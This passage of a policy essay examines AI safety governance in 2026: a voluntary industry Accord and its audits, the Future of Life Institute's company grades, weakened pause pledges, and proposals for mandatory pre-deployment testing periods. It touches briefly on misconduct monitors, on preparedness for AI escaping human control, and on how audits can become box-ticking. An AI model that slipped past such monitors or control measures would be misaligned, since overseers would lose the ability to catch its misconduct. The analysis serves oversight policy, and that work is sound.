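The wording of the audit is a bigger concern. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch 60% of serious misconduct, and it does. The monitor is operating as intended, but the company may still be wrong to release the model.

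Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

Seven companies made a similar promise to the Biden White House in 2023. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists their commitment to internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts. Several have since given outsiders early access to many of their models. But the promise set no minimum time for testing, so a company could keep it while giving some testers only three days.

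The new Accord may have more effect at companies that have done less on safety so far. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so forming one would be a real change there. Anthropic and OpenAI already have safety teams and have let evaluators inside, so they may have little left to do by December 31.

### How well have companies kept their promises?

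The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies. Staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. They also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

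Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each concentrating on the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Marks were lowest for preparing for AI that could escape human control, and no company got better than a D+ there.

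Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also said they would support slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Nobody had defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when it ended.

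The reviewers also found that test results were only weakly linked to release decisions. They recommended that OpenAI's leaders no longer be able to override its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a launch without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

These observations are useful, but the letter grades are much less precise than they look. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28. A score of 2.3 would have kept it at C+, and a single reviewer could have made that difference by raising one grade by a full letter. Small changes in grade between editions are therefore weak evidence that a company has become more or less careful.

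The index relies mainly on public documents, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It is also hard to tell from the index whether a company does little safety work or does a lot and publishes little. The index tracks published safety research and outside testing, but none of its indicators measures the share of staff or money that goes to safety. A company could improve its grade by publishing better documents without giving its researchers more time.

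The panel's views matter too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several reviewers have strong concerns about advanced AI, and that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers add safety controls themselves. This is fair for business customers, but it doesn't cover people who download a model to misuse it.

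The panel's leanings probably affect how harshly it grades. They matter much less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy. The evidence also ends before OpenAI slowed down Astra in August and cancelled Astra's successor in September, both of which would have counted in the company's favour.

### Proposals for compulsory checks

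On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories wanted governments to make a coordinated slowdown possible. An employee who thinks development is going too fast can resign or complain, but can't slow down other companies.

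Dario Amodei proposed more specific rules that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing, and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would require a developer to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

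If a company finished such a model on March 1, a 60-day wait would prevent its engineers from using it to develop a successor until April 30, though they could keep working with older models. The wait would apply to this internal use regardless of when the company launched the model.

The extra time could be very valuable to testers. If a fault takes an average of 60 days to find, as in the earlier illustration, they have these chances of finding it:

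| Time available | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| 7 days, a typical recent window | 11% |
| 30 days, as in the federal order | 39% |
| 60 days | 63% |
| 90 days | 78% |

These figures assume that testers get the model on the first day and work on it throughout. If the law required a wait but not access or staff, two months could pass without anyone testing the model. It would be sensible for the law to include the EU code's list of what testers need.

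Lawmakers would also have to define "much stronger". If it meant ten points on some benchmark, a company could build three models that each gained four points and never have to wait. Regulators could solve this, as the EU code suggests, by comparing each new model with the last one that went through the full process, so that small gains would add up.

### Competition, capture and box-ticking

Sacks has argued that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" (quoted in CGTN, 2026). According to Newsday (2026), Trump postponed signing the June order because he worried that a similar policy could weaken the country's lead in technology.

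A rule that covers every leading American developer keeps careful companies from falling behind their domestic rivals, but it doesn't slow down companies abroad. A developer that went through two 75-day waits a year and made no progress during either would lose about five months of its lead annually. The real loss should be much smaller, since engineers could keep working with older models and fix faults that would otherwise cause delays later. Some loss would remain, however, and a country with only a small lead might reasonably refuse to accept it without an international agreement. This is a good reason for the kind of effort the employees requested.

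Sacks also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that large companies support rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. A $5 million audit would cost about 0.1% of Anthropic's reported 2025 revenue but more than 9% of what Minimax earned in the first nine months of that year. Lawmakers can address much of this worry by exempting smaller developers, as California does with its $500 million revenue threshold.

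Capture is a more serious risk when companies write the standards themselves. Under the Accord, the six signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and auditors they hire will check their controls. Amodei's plan would at least give the government some of the power. OpenAI has endorsed the approach of the three state laws as the basis for a national standard. It may sincerely want one set of rules instead of 50, but these rules also require little of a company that already publishes a framework.

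The evidence best supports the objection that audits can become box-ticking. The Illinois and Accord audits both start from what a company has chosen to do, and an auditing firm that depends on repeat business has little reason to criticise that choice. Laws could instead require auditors to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, much as METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's risk report. The EU code requires companies to give regulators at least five randomly chosen examples of a model's behaviour from each relevant test, which makes it harder to present only the flattering ones.

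Very detailed rules can become outdated, because a test written into law in 2026 may be too easy for the models of 2027. To avoid this, the EU code requires state-of-the-art methods without naming particular tests, but companies and regulators can then disagree about which methods qualify.

Testing time is probably the easiest minimum to put into law. A spending rule, such as the proposal to give safety a third of research budgets, would encourage companies to relabel existing work as safety research. The date an evaluator first got access to a model is much harder to disguise, because the evaluator knows it too. A law could require companies to publish that date, the launch date, and any important changes to the model between them. Regulators could then set a minimum testing period for major new models and allow shorter periods for small updates.
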